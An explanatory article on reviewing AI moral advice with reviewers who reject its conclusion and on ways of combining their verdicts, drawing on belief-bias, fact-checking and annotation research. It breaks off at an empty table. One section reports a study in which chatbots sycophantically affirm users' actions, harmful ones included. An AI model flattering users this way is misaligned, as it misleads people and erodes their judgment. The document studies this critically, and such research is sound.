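# Reviewing AI moral answers with people who disagree: mixed panels, opposed reviewers and ways of combining their verdicts

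## What it means to review a moral answer with people who disagree

A moral answer is an output from an AI system that judges an act right or wrong, or advises someone what they ought to do. Companies and researchers pay reviewers, called annotators or raters in the machine-learning literature, to read such answers and rate or criticise them. In a review with people who disagree, the operator sends the answer to some people who are likely to reject its conclusion, keeps a record of the reviewers' disagreement instead of settling it by vote, or does both.

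People include reviewers who disagree because of two concerns. First, a reviewer who shares the system's conclusion may overlook mistakes in the argument for it, because people tend to judge an argument's logic by whether they believe its conclusion. Psychologists call this belief bias. Second, a small panel may outvote people whose moral views should be reflected in the result.

Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether it would be wrong to move his mother into a care home against her wishes. She is 84, lives alone and refuses to leave her house. She has fallen twice since the winter, and her doctor recently diagnosed early dementia. He and his sister take turns checking on her. The chatbot replies, without expressing any doubt, that the move would not be wrong. It says that a frail parent's safety comes first, and that because the dementia means she can no longer decide where to live, the decision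 now falls to her children. It adds that she will be upset at first and that he should plan the move with his sister.

The advice is kind and sounds sensible, but it includes the false claim that a diagnosis of early dementia by itself removes a person's ability to decide where to live. Many people at that stage can still understand and weigh the choice, and only an assessment of this woman, about this decision, could establish whether she can. Much of the argument depends on the false claim, because it makes overriding her wishes look like making a decision she can't make herself. A reader who already thinks she should move has little reason to question it.

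### Where the reviewers' verdicts go

Developers use human verdicts to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), reviewers compare or rate a model's answers. The developer fits a second model to predict those verdicts as a single number, the reward, and then adjusts the first model so that its answers get a higher reward. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) points out that most such methods assume everyone's preferences come from one underlying reward function. These methods therefore treat disagreement among reviewers as noise. If reviewers approve the care-home answer, training pushes the model towards more answers like it, including the mistaken clause.

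Verdicts also serve as the answer key in tests of language models. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers that evaluate the models' ethical competence. In 52 of them (75%), researchers scored the model against a reference verdict, which might come from crowd workers or experts. If the reference came from crowd workers, the care-home answer would score as correct when most of them favoured the move. Only ten papers assessed whether a verdict fell within the range that reasonable people could hold, and 27 looked at the quality of the reasoning. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham (UAB), May and co-authors at Google DeepMind and other universities argue in *Nature* that current tests do not prove moral competence, and that public trust requires showing how and why a model responds as it does.

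Finally, a reviewer can block or correct a particular answer, before or after the user sees it. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation, describes a general shift from people writing labels to people auditing what a machine has written. It reports that people in the auditing role are more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion than to do the work of disagreeing with it. The evidence comes from labelling tasks in general, not moral advice, but the care-home answer is certainly plausible, so reviewers may be inclined to confirm it too.

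### What a majority vote removes

When reviewers disagree, the operator needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns several verdicts into one decision, score or report. The usual rule is a majority vote. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes how a practitioner typically pays several annotators to label each example, takes the majority's label as "ground truth", and trains a model on it, so the model learns the largest group's point of view.

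Studies in which several people review each answer often use three reviewers per answer. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of AI answers to gender-related prompts from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, with an average of 3.1 raters per answer. Raters gave different scores in 85.3% of cases, though this includes differences of a single point on a five-point scale.

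On a panel of three, a minority view is usually absent or outvoted. Suppose that one person in five in the pool would reject the care-home answer, and that the operator draws three reviewers at random. On 51% of panels nobody rejects it (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), and on another 38% one reviewer rejects it and is outvoted. Those who reject it win the vote on the remaining 10%. On a panel of nine they win about 2% of the time, because a majority vote measures only which camp is larger, and a larger panel identifies that camp more reliably.

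These losses affect some reviewers more than others. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) examines eight fairly subjective tasks. For many of them, a significant proportion of annotators had very low agreement with the majority label (0 to 0.4). *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) reports that members of the group targeted by a possibly hateful statement often disagree with most of its raters, and may have relevant experience. Neither finding concerns AI moral answers, but applied to the care-home case, they would suggest asking whether the panel includes old people who have faced such a move themselves.

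In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), Chua, Lee and colleagues asked 20 Malaysians to judge AI answers to value-laden local questions. Three participants judged three answers to each prompt and could accept as many as they liked. On 85 of 107 prompts (79%), at least two answers were each accepted by a majority of the judges. Training on only the top answer can therefore discard a view that most judges accept. Answers in position C came top on only 14 prompts but had majority acceptance on 73. The study is small, and ties must be common because each answer could receive only zero to three acceptances. The tie-breaking rule may partly explain why answers in position A came top on 57 prompts and those in position B on only 36, even though B's answers received more acceptances in total (220 against 212).

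A vote can also yield a position that no reviewer holds. Suppose Anna thinks that the mother is able to decide and that an able person's wish must prevail, so moving her is wrong. Ben agrees that she is able to decide but thinks that safety can override her wish, so moving her is not wrong. Carla thinks that an able person's wish must prevail but believes that the mother is not able to decide, so moving her is not wrong. By two votes to one on each question, the panel finds that she is able to decide, that an able person's wish must prevail, and that moving her against her wish is not wrong. These findings contradict each other, even though each reviewer's own views are consistent. Snoswell and colleagues warn of this kind of inconsistency in pooled moral judgments, and *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) describes a similar problem in hate-speech data, where majority voting can give opposite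 labels to two sentences with similar content.

### Telling a defect from a contested verdict

A defect is a fault in a moral output that a reviewer can demonstrate without settling the moral question. The clause about dementia is a defect, and two doctors who disagree about whether the mother should move would both strike it out. The son would still have to decide whether her safety outweighs her wish, and reasonable people differ on that. Their answers are contested verdicts, which fact-checking cannot settle.

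The table gives a working classification of defects. Only the false premise occurs in the chatbot's actual reply. The other defects come from hypothetical, worse versions of it.

| Defect | Care-home example | What would demonstrate it |
|---|---|---|
| False factual premise | Early dementia means that she cannot decide where to live | Medical guidance on capacity to make decisions |
| Invalid inference | She has fallen twice at home, so a care home is the only safe place for her | An alternative that fits the same facts, such as daily visits from a carer |
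| Omitted consideration or affected person | The reply ignores the sister who shares the caring | The user's own message, which mentions her |
| Inconsistent treatment of parallel cases | The same chatbot tells a daughter to respect her father's refusal in matching circumstances | The two replies side by side |

The line is firmer in the first two rows than in the last two, which depend on partly moral judgments. A reviewer who calls an omission a fault must hold that the missing consideration matters, and one who calls two cases parallel must hold that the differences between them are morally irrelevant. Reviewers can usually agree on these judgments more easily than on the verdict itself, but a determined opponent could present a moral objection as an "omission", and an operator should expect some of that.

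Snoswell and colleagues draw a compatible distinction from the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that reasonable people in a free society will go on disagreeing. They would ask an AI adviser to keep its verdicts within an acceptable range, give adequate reasons, treat similar cases alike and make only reasonable mistakes. They would not ask it to match a moral ground truth, which they consider out of reach except in extreme cases. A reviewer who dislikes an answer's conclusion can still test its reasons and consistency.

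Vote counts alone do not distinguish defects from contested verdicts. Three annotators labelled each post in HateXplain, a hate-speech dataset, and they disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) compares the words annotators highlighted as grounds for their labels. Among pairs who split between "hate speech" and "offensive", 58% had highlighted largely the same words, which points more to different thresholds than to careless reading. The researchers acknowledge that any single two-to-one split could still reflect one person's misreading.

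Disagreement about AI answers has similarly mixed causes. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, cite two datasets of preferences between AI answers in which over 30% of examples contain disagreement and pure error accounts for fewer than a quarter of those cases. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, traced most disagreements in such data to matters like underspecified requests and response style, so not all the disagreement left after removing errors is moral pluralism.

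So a reviewer has to give a reason along with a verdict. *VariErr NLI* (2024) applies this idea to judging whether one sentence follows from another. Annotators explain their labels and then judge the explanations, including their own, which helps to expose errors. The paper notes that the field still lacks a theory for distinguishing error from legitimate variation. For the care-home answer, an operator has no way to check "It is wrong to move her", but can check "early dementia does not settle whether she can decide" against a medical reference.

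### Choosing the reviewers and combining their verdicts

Adversarial assignment means deliberately sending an output to one or more opposed reviewers, people the operator expects to reject its conclusion. The operator bases that expectation on a reviewer's viewpoint, a stable moral or political position that the reviewer has stated or shown in past ratings. Whether a reviewer is opposed depends on the output. Someone who thinks old people should always have the last word on where they live is an opposed reviewer for the care-home answer, but would be a friendly one if the chatbot had told the son to leave his mother where she is. A viewpoint-diverse panel is a milder version, in which the operator fills a set proportion of the seats from each opposing camp.

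In disagreement-preserving aggregation, the operator keeps the reviewers' disagreement visible after collecting their verdicts. He might publish the full spread of verdicts or a separate score for each viewpoint. If he needs a single decision, he can attach the dissent to it. Xu and colleagues offer the courts as a model, since judges issue one binding ruling by majority and record the dissenting opinions beside it.

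A process that uses both ideas has five steps: find the reviewers' viewpoints, route the output, review it, combine the verdicts, and act on them. For the care-home answer, the operator might first ask reviewers how much weight a parent's refusal should carry, then send the answer to two who give the refusal great weight and two who give it little. Each reviewer writes down a verdict and any faults. The operator records the split over the conclusion separately from the objection about dementia. He then has someone check the objection, and corrects the answer.

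Either idea works without the other, but the panels of three show why an operator may want both. On 51% of them no dissenter was present, which only a change in routing can fix. On another 38%, the majority vote overrode a single dissenter. If the operator reserves one seat for an opposed reviewer who rejects the answer, draws the other two at random and keeps the majority vote, the answer still passes 64% of the time. If the operator instead keeps the random draw and preserves every verdict, the lone dissents stay on record, but half of the panels still report unanimous approval.

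Munir and colleagues divide the annotation literature in the same way, identifying one gap in how practitioners allocate work to annotators and another in how they represent the results. Chua and colleagues argue that, in AI training, a diverse pool of raters can still produce a one-sided reward if the developer reduces their disagreement to a single number.

Ali and colleagues come close to testing aggregation alone. They used the same ratings throughout and varied how they handled disagreement. Models trained on every individual rating cut toxicity by roughly 53% more than models trained on majority votes. However, the study measured toxicity rather than the soundness of moral advice, and individual ratings outnumber majority labels by about three to one, so some of the gain may come from extra data unless the team matched the training sets for size. Jury learning also preserves disagreement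 without sending the new answer to anyone. It predicts each annotator's verdict and lets the operator choose which kinds of annotators make up the jury.

Adversarial assignment doesn't need a panel. One opposed reviewer can read the care-home answer and report the false clause, and the operator can check the report without counting votes.

### Catching defects or representing people

An operator may want to catch defects or to represent people fairly, and these aims favor different panel designs. For catching defects, one correct objection is enough, even if the person who raised it holds an unpopular view or nine other reviewers missed the fault. If opponents look harder for defects, it makes sense to fill the panel with them. The drawback is that somebody must spend time checking false alarms, which are objections to outputs that have no defect.

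Representing people fairly means representing their views in proportion. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* mentions one source of this ideal, the "public reason" view that a government may use coercive power only on principles that all could reasonably accept. A chatbot giving advice about a care home coerces nobody, so the argument does not fully apply, but one system giving a great many families the same verdict raises a related concern. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, stress that finding one broadly acceptable answer is different from representing the range of views and how common each is. They also show how an accurate overall figure can mislead. Suppose 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group favour an option. A model that swaps the two groups' figures gets the overall 50% right but is wrong about each group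 by 60 percentage points.

Estimating what proportion of people hold each view takes many more reviewers than finding faults in an answer. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, estimate that representing opinion on a single item takes dozens of annotators, if not hundreds. Reliable testing can need nearly as many people. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), accounting for how each rater behaves across items raised the best number of raters per item for one error measure from 40 to 100 on a dataset of chatbot safety ratings, and from 9 to 20 on a toxicity dataset.

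The instructions have to differ as well. Röttger and colleagues gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 annotators. Those asked whether they personally felt a post was hateful agreed 73.9% of the time, and those given only a short definition agreed 72.5% of the time. Those given detailed guidelines agreed 93.7% of the time, so the detail seems to have raised agreement. Disagreement among people applying one standard means that somebody erred or that the standard is unclear, but among people reporting their own beliefs it may simply be the finding. The experiment concerned hate speech, but the same choice comes up when reviewing any moral output. A single approval rating doesn't separate answers to "Is anything in this answer untrue?" from answers to "Do you think he should move her?"

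Three opposed reviewers might well find the false clause about dementia in the care-home answer. But the operator picked them because they opposed the answer's conclusion, so their unanimous rejection of it would not show what the public thinks. A cross-section of a hundred people would give a fair idea of public opinion, but if two of them noticed the mistake, a report of percentages would show their finding as 2%.

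## Whether reviewers miss errors they agree with and opponents catch them

Sending a moral answer to opposed reviewers is worth the trouble only if they find defects that sympathetic reviewers overlook. Most of the evidence comes from psychology studies of liberals and conservatives judging political arguments, and from studies of people checking the accuracy of news and social media posts. In both settings, people object more readily to material that favours the other side, even when nothing is wrong with it, so an operator can't treat an opponent's objection as proof of a defect.

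### How belief bias works

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. Someone can judge validity without knowing whether the premises are true and without liking the conclusion. Take this argument about the mother in the care-home case:

*Everyone who ought to live in a care home is unsafe living alone. The mother is unsafe living alone. Therefore, she ought to live in a care home.*

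The argument is invalid because its first premise allows for people who are unsafe alone but ought to stay at home with a daily carer, and the mother may be one of them. A reader who already thinks she should move is likely to find the conclusion believable and accept the argument. Someone who thinks she should stay has a reason to look for the mistake.

Reversing the first premise, so that everyone who is unsafe living alone ought to live in a care home, makes the argument valid. A reader who wants the mother to stay at home should now attack that premise, which is far too sweeping. His opposition to the conclusion helps him see that the original argument is invalid, but here belief bias inclines him to say, wrongly, that the conclusion doesn't follow.

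### Liberals and conservatives judging the same arguments

Gampa, Wojcik and colleagues (2019), in *(Ideo)Logical Reasoning*, ran three studies of this effect in politics. The first used 924 visitors to YourMorals.org, a website where volunteers fill in psychological surveys. Of these, 490 were liberal, 324 conservative and 110 moderate. Each volunteer judged 16 short arguments, half of them valid. Eight of the 16 had conclusions that liberals tend to believe, such as that abortion is not murder, and the other eight had conclusions that conservatives tend to believe, such as that tax increases harm the economy. Volunteers had to assume that every premise was true and judge only whether the conclusion followed. They judged 73% of the arguments correctly.

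In the second study, 1,489 visitors to Project Implicit, another research website, first practised on four easy arguments and learned the correct answer after each one. They then judged four political arguments in more conversational language, on abortion, capital punishment, affirmative action and government intervention. They got 53% right, barely better than guessing. In the third study, a nationally representative sample of 1,109 liberals and conservatives, excluding moderates, judged the same political arguments and got 56% right.

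The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for each step from the liberal end of a seven-point scale towards the conservative end. The figures are based on interpreting the published slopes as changes in probability, which fits the odds ratios the researchers also report.

| Type of argument | YourMorals volunteers | Project Implicit visitors, after training | National sample |
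|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid, conservative conclusion | −6 | −3 | −2 |
| Invalid, liberal conclusion | +2 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Valid, liberal conclusion | −6 | −2 | No clear change |
| Valid, conservative conclusion | +1 | No clear change | +1 (borderline) |

Liberals caught more of the invalid arguments for conservative conclusions than conservatives did in all three samples. The gap between a person one step from the liberal end of the scale and a person one step from the conservative end was about 24 points among the YourMorals volunteers and about 8 in the national sample. Conservatives caught more of the invalid arguments for liberal conclusions only among the YourMorals volunteers, and by a smaller margin. Gampa and colleagues conclude that each side is better at finding flaws in the other's arguments, but their evidence is much weaker for conservatives than for liberals.

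They also warn against using the results to decide which side is more biased, because the arguments probably didn't divide the two sides equally. In the national sample, conservatives' average agreement with the conservative conclusions differed from their agreement with the liberal ones by 1.48 points, compared with 0.39 points for liberals. On arguments without political content, the two sides did equally well.

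Opponents also made mistakes that sympathetic readers avoided. More conservative participants more often rejected valid arguments for liberal conclusions, both among the YourMorals volunteers and after the training. Liberals were slightly more likely than conservatives to reject valid arguments for conservative conclusions, though this difference is clear only among the YourMorals volunteers.

Gampa and colleagues' results suggest that opponents mostly reject more arguments, rather than being better at telling good ones from bad. Among the YourMorals volunteers, each step towards the conservative end of the scale raised the odds of accepting an argument with a conservative conclusion, relative to one with a liberal conclusion, by 49%. That shift was almost the same for valid and invalid arguments (a ratio of 0.99, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.93 to 1.04). The other two studies found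 no clear difference in the shift between valid and invalid arguments either. Readers would produce the same pattern if they set a higher standard for arguments whose conclusions they disliked.

If opposed reviewers of AI answers behave this way, the operator should weigh the same verdict differently depending on who gives it. An opponent who rejects the reasoning in the care-home answer was inclined to reject it anyway, so his verdict is weaker evidence of a defect than the same verdict from someone who thinks the mother should move. But if the opponent says the reasoning is sound, he has approved it against his own inclination, so his approval is better evidence than a supporter's.

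Opponents would still miss many errors. After the training, Project Implicit visitors were much more accurate on valid arguments (about 70% correct) than on invalid ones (a little over a third), by a rough calculation from the published odds ratio. They evidently accepted most of what they read. A somewhat higher bar helps when people accept too much, but an operator who sends an answer to one opponent and gets no objections shouldn't assume the answer has no defects.

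### Training, money and careful thinking

An operator who could train sympathetic reviewers to ignore the conclusion would have less need to recruit opponents. Training did not eliminate belief bias in Gampa and colleagues' second study, and because every participant was trained, the result doesn't show whether training reduced it. The drop from 73% to 53% doesn't show that training does harm either, because the arguments and the participants had both changed.

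Keller, Hazelaar and colleagues (2023), in *Political ideology and environmentalism impair logical reasoning*, repeated the basic experiment and then tried paying people to be accurate. They linked the premises with nonsense words, so participants could not judge the premises by what they knew. In one valid argument, all abortions are "mibs" and all "mibs" are a personal choice, so all abortions are a personal choice. Other topics included capital punishment, gun control, immigration, health care and same-sex marriage. Participants stated their political views a week before the reasoning task, which made the purpose of the experiment less obvious.

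In the first of their four studies, with 141 Americans, liberals and conservatives were each better than the other group at recognizing valid arguments for their own side and invalid arguments for the other side. Political views made no difference to accuracy on arguments about animals, plants and objects. The sample was small and included nobody who was very conservative, but the result supports conservatives' advantage in spotting invalid liberal arguments, which Gampa and colleagues found clearly in only one sample. Of the 178 people who finished the task, the researchers excluded 37 from the analysis for marking every conclusion as correct. A review process would also have trouble with reviewers who approve everything, whatever their politics.

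The researchers then offered bonuses for correct answers in three further studies, and the bias remained. The last study, with 95 young Germans, used arguments about environmentalism instead of the divide between liberals and conservatives. Paying extra for correct verdicts may therefore do little to make sympathetic reviewers more critical, at least when they are judging short arguments.

A habit of careful thinking does not seem to solve the problem either. Keller and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Calvillo and co-authors in which people more inclined to stop and question their first answer reasoned better overall but were no less influenced by their politics. Aspernäs and co-authors (2023) found the same kind of political bias in a representative sample of Swedes, using issues such as climate change and gender-neutral education. They saw a hint that analytical thinking helped people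 on the right overcome the bias, but it was not statistically significant.

Several arguments in these experiments are moral. Gampa and colleagues used one in which a fictional judge believes that people have the right to end the life of any living thing that is not a person. She also believes that a fetus is a person, and concludes that nobody has the right to end its life. The conclusion doesn't follow, because her first belief leaves open whether people may sometimes end the life of a person. Someone who opposes abortion may well miss the error. However, the main analyses combine the topics, so they don't show whether the bias is stronger or weaker for abortion than for government intervention.

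Even the moral arguments in these experiments are easier to check than a chatbot's advice. Participants read two stated premises and a conclusion, whereas a reviewer of the care-home answer has to work out what its premises are. Participants also had to accept every premise, so the experiments test whether opponents find invalid inferences. The defect in the care-home answer is instead a false premise about dementia, and research on fact-checking is closer to that problem.

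### Partisans who check facts

In 2021 Twitter began a pilot of Birdwatch, later renamed Community Notes, in which volunteers flag tweets as misleading and write notes explaining why. In *Birds of a Feather Don't Fact-Check Each Other* (2022), Allen, Martel and Rand found that participants were more likely to flag tweets from the other side of politics, and more likely to rate notes as helpful when the writer shared their politics. According to MIT Sloan, where the researchers worked, professional fact-checkers examined 57 of the flagged tweets, and at least one of them agreed that the tweet was misleading in 86% of cases.

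The result is encouraging because politically motivated volunteers could have flagged accurate tweets to annoy their opponents, but most of these flags had some basis. However, all 57 tweets had already been flagged, so the sample can't show how many misleading tweets the volunteers missed. Requiring only one professional to agree is also lenient, since the chance that at least one will object to a tweet rises with the number asked. And because volunteers chose what to flag, they may have picked the other side's most obviously false tweets, which a supporter of that side might have flagged too.

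A later working paper partly answers these objections. Martel, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing Partisan Motives to Combat Misinformation*, showed 2,380 Americans a page of 80 headlines. Sixty were political, split equally between true and false and between pro-Democrat and pro-Republican. The other 20 were about entertainment. Participants could flag any headline they thought was false or misleading, but had to explain each flag in writing. This version of the paper had not yet been peer reviewed.

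The survey allows a fairer comparison between opponents and supporters because everyone saw the same headlines. The published regression and the total number of flags imply that participants flagged about 17% of the false headlines that favoured the other party and 14% of those that favoured their own. For true headlines, the figures were about 4% and 3%. Opposition raised the odds of flagging a headline by about a quarter, whether it was true or false. Opponents were again a little stricter, but not noticeably better at telling true political headlines from false ones.

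How much participants cared about politics made a bigger difference. Martel and colleagues combined political knowledge, strength of views and dislike of the other party into one measure of political motivation, then divided participants in half by their scores. The less motivated half flagged about 9% of false headlines, and the more motivated half about 22%. The more motivated half flagged only slightly more of the true and entertainment headlines, about 4.0% compared with 3.4%. They also showed more partisan bias in their flagging, but made up for it by flagging many more false headlines on both sides.

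Some of that advantage may come from knowledge, since people who follow politics know more of the facts. But the researchers found similar results when they looked separately at knowledge, strength of views and dislike of the other party. Effort probably matters as well. In the survey, 30.7% of participants flagged nothing, even though they were paid and had been asked to look for misinformation. An operator who pays a reviewer to write a report on one answer would remove some of this difference in effort, because the reviewer couldn't just scroll past it.

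The researchers then took a larger Birdwatch sample of 461 tweets that participants had flagged between January and June 2021, and hired two professional fact-checkers to judge them. Most of the participants' notes (79.4%) agreed with the professionals that the tweet was misleading. Where the researchers could infer the participants' politics, the flags were distributed as follows.

| Flagged tweet | Judged misleading by professionals | Judged not misleading |
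|---|---|---|
| Favoured the other side | 67.1% | 16.2% |
| Favoured the participant's own side | 11.8% | 4.8% |

About 83% of the flags were on tweets that favoured the other side. Of those flags, 81% were correct by the professionals' standard, against 71% of the flags on tweets that favoured the participant's own side, so political hostility did not make the flags less reliable. But the comparison can't show that opponents have better judgment, because participants chose which tweets to challenge. The sample also included every tweet with at least three notes, and these may be easier to recognise as misleading.

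In this sample, participants with more extreme politics flagged more tweets than moderates did, but their flags were no more accurate. In the survey, by contrast, more motivated participants were also more discerning. The two measures differ, because the Birdwatch analysis used the accounts people followed to infer how extreme they were and did not test their knowledge. Operators therefore have some reason to look for reviewers who are interested and well informed, and less reason to look for the most extreme opponents.

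These studies give more hope than the reasoning experiments that reviewers would catch the error in the care-home answer, because its claim about dementia is a matter of fact, like the claim in a headline. Someone who has spent years arguing that old people should choose where they live may also know the relevant rules. But a single sentence within sympathetic advice is easier to miss than a false headline, and none of the fact-checking participants had to find such a sentence.

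### When people agree with an AI system

There is good evidence that people like AI answers that agree with them, but less evidence about whether they miss defects as a result. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta on 11,587 queries to measure how often the models affirm what a user has done or plans to do. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 3 models, which are no longer current, so newer models may behave differently.

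On general requests for advice, human respondents endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48 percentage points higher. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose posts where the community had judged that the writer was, so the human affirmation rate was zero by design. The models affirmed the writer in 51% of these posts. On statements about harmful acts, such as deceiving someone or forging a signature, the models affirmed the action 47% of the time. The paper's summary figure, that models affirmed users "49% more often than humans", appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47 percentage points.

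The percentages leave out answers that took no clear side. On the general requests, the typical model explicitly approved or disapproved of the user's action in only 885 of 3,027 answers. Siding with a user against a Reddit community is not a defect in itself, because the community's judgment is contested. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the forum may have its own norms, though they got similar results when they used paid online workers as the comparison.

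They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being in a conflict where the online community had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that approved or disapproved of their actions. In the third, 800 participants talked to a chatbot about a real conflict of their own. Those who received approval became more convinced that they were right and rated the replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. Participants often described the flattering models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", although the main paper does not report how often.

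The approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, yet people still preferred them. Leaving out that point of view is close to omitting a consideration, a defect that a reviewer might look for. If the son in the care-home case already wants to move his mother, he may also think the chatbot's answer is fair and not notice how little it says about her reasons for staying.

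These experiments don't directly test whether people miss errors in answers they agree with. Cheng and colleagues asked participants to rate the replies, not to look for mistakes. Participants also had a personal stake in the verdict, or imagined one, whereas a paid reviewer judges advice to a stranger. Such a reviewer might be harder to flatter, but could still agree with the answer's conclusion and accept a bad argument for it.

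A 2025 study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025), provides some evidence that people can notice a slant in answers they agree with. In 180,126 assessments, 10,007 Americans compared pairs of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics and judged which way they leaned. Participants saw nearly all the models as leaning left, and many Democrats agreed. According to Stanford GSB, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that participants saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's models as the most slanted.

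Many Democrats recognised a tilt towards their own side, at least when the researchers asked them about slant and gave them two answers to compare. We wouldn't expect this if people simply regarded whatever they agree with as neutral. Operators may therefore get more from sympathetic reviewers by asking a specific question than by asking whether an answer is good. But Democrats may not have noticed the slant as often or as strongly as Republicans did.

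Recognising a slant is also different from finding a defect. A Democrat can say that an answer leans left and still think it is correct. Most of the topics in the study involved conflicts between values, where an answer can favour one side without stating anything false. Models prompted to be neutral gave more ambivalent answers, which participants saw as less slanted. The same prompt could make the care-home answer sound more balanced by adding arguments for letting the mother stay, without correcting the false claim about dementia.

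None of these experiments counted the defects that reviewers found in AI moral answers whose conclusions they rejected. A direct test could take answers on both sides of several moral questions, plant known defects in some of them, and randomly assign the answers to supporters and opponents. Researchers would count the planted defects each group found and the groundless objections it raised. They would also need a group of supporters told explicitly to look for faults. The opponents in the reasoning and headline studies were mainly stricter, so supporters told to be strict might find just as many defects.

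## Predicting who will disagree and sending them the output

An operator who wants an opponent to read the care-home answer has to predict who will disagree with it. Several research groups have measured how accurate such predictions are. Most predicted ratings of toxic comments or unsafe chatbot conversations. One predicted moral verdicts, but on people's behaviour rather than AI answers.

To route an answer, the operator first writes down its conclusion as a position that somebody could reject, in this case that moving the mother against her wishes is not wrong. He then estimates where each available reviewer stands on that question and turns the estimate into a probability that she will reject the conclusion. If Ruth has a 70% chance of rejecting it and Tom has a 10% chance, Ruth is an opposed reviewer and Tom is a friendly one. The operator uses these probabilities to pick reviewers,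 but sends a share of answers to people drawn at random to check whether his estimates are accurate.

The first step is hard because many AI answers don't take a side, including most of the replies to general requests for advice in Cheng and colleagues' study. An answer that only lists considerations has no conclusion to oppose, so the operator might send it to one reviewer from each camp. Other answers draw several conclusions. The chatbot also told the son that the decision now falls to him and his sister, and a reviewer could agree with the move but reject that claim.

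### Three ways to estimate a viewpoint

The operator can estimate a reviewer's viewpoint from her demographic group, from a questionnaire about her values, or from her past ratings.

Demographic information is the easiest to collect, but it reveals little about an individual. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) analysed eight datasets of safety ratings that record raters' demographics and where they come from. Age, gender and, where available, ethnicity reduced the unexplained variation between raters by 5.25% on average, while cultural zone, which groups countries by the values their people express in surveys, reduced it by 5.08%.

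These percentages describe how strict raters are overall, so groups could still differ sharply on particular items. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) looked for such differences in ratings of harmful language. In the two datasets it analysed in full, no rater characteristic had a clear effect by itself, but in one of them hateful words affected older raters' judgments more than younger raters'. Saakyan and colleagues estimate that a pool without enough cultural variety would pass roughly 10% of items as safe when people from some cultural background would call them unsafe. An operator who wants a panel to represent people therefore still needs to know which groups are on it.

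An operator who wants to find an individual opponent needs a better predictor than age. An 80-year-old reviewer may have faced a move like the mother's, but her age doesn't show which side she took. Suppose 30% of older reviewers and 20% of younger ones would reject the care-home answer. Seven times out of ten, an operator who picks an older reviewer for the opposed seat would still get someone who accepts the answer.

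Political affiliation can be a better predictor on political questions. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, found it highly predictive of answers to an American opinion survey, while demographics added very little in their other datasets. An operator could probably use party to find opponents for an answer about abortion. Party seems less useful for an answer about care homes, because the parties have no well-known opposing positions on them.

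A questionnaire can ask about the disputed value directly. In *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree*, Jaggi, Murali and colleagues (2024) improved predictions of individual toxicity ratings by combining raters' survey answers, demographics and rating histories. When they replaced the real demographics with guesses based on the survey answers, the predictions were about as good, so demographics may add little to what a survey captures. Maurer and colleagues also found that raters' attitudes played a strong role.

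For the care-home answer, the operator might ask reviewers how much weight a parent's refusal should carry when she is at risk of falling. That should be more useful than asking whether they are liberal or conservative, but he would need new questions for each topic. Saakyan and colleagues consider it too costly to collect individual values on a large scale. They also mention that crowd workers with several nationalities may report whichever one earns the highest wages. Similarly, if an operator pays extra for a scarce viewpoint, some reviewers will claim to hold it, and he can't verify their values with a document as he could their nationality.

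Past ratings are the best of the three signals when the operator has them. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict individual ratings in five tasks. One task used 36,050 judgments by 104 people on whether chatbot conversations were safe. Predictions improved a little when the researchers gave the model each rater's age, gender, race and education, and much more when they instead gave it an identification number for each rater, which let it learn that person's habits. Adding demographics to the identification number made no substantial difference. Most of the apparent benefit of demographics came from raters with a unique combination of attributes, which worked like an identification number.

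Neither kind of information helped with raters who were missing from the training data. Orlikowski and colleagues did not show the model any of these raters' ratings, however, so the result may not apply to an operator who can collect a few from a new hire. Sorensen and colleagues gave their model a few ratings from each new rater as examples, and its predictions improved on all four of their large datasets. They also had a language model summarise each rater's examples in a written "value profile", which kept over 70% of the useful information. Value profiles predicted ratings better than demographics in all but one of the five datasets that allowed the comparison, the opinion survey. One of the large datasets contains moral judgments, but its "raters" are written values, rights and duties, not people.

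The best evidence on predicting real people's moral verdicts comes from *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues, 2025). The data contain 212,000 verdicts by 13,000 commenters on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, like the forum in Cheng and colleagues' study. The researchers tried to predict each commenter's verdict on a new post from that person's other comments in the forum.

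| What the model received about the commenter | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
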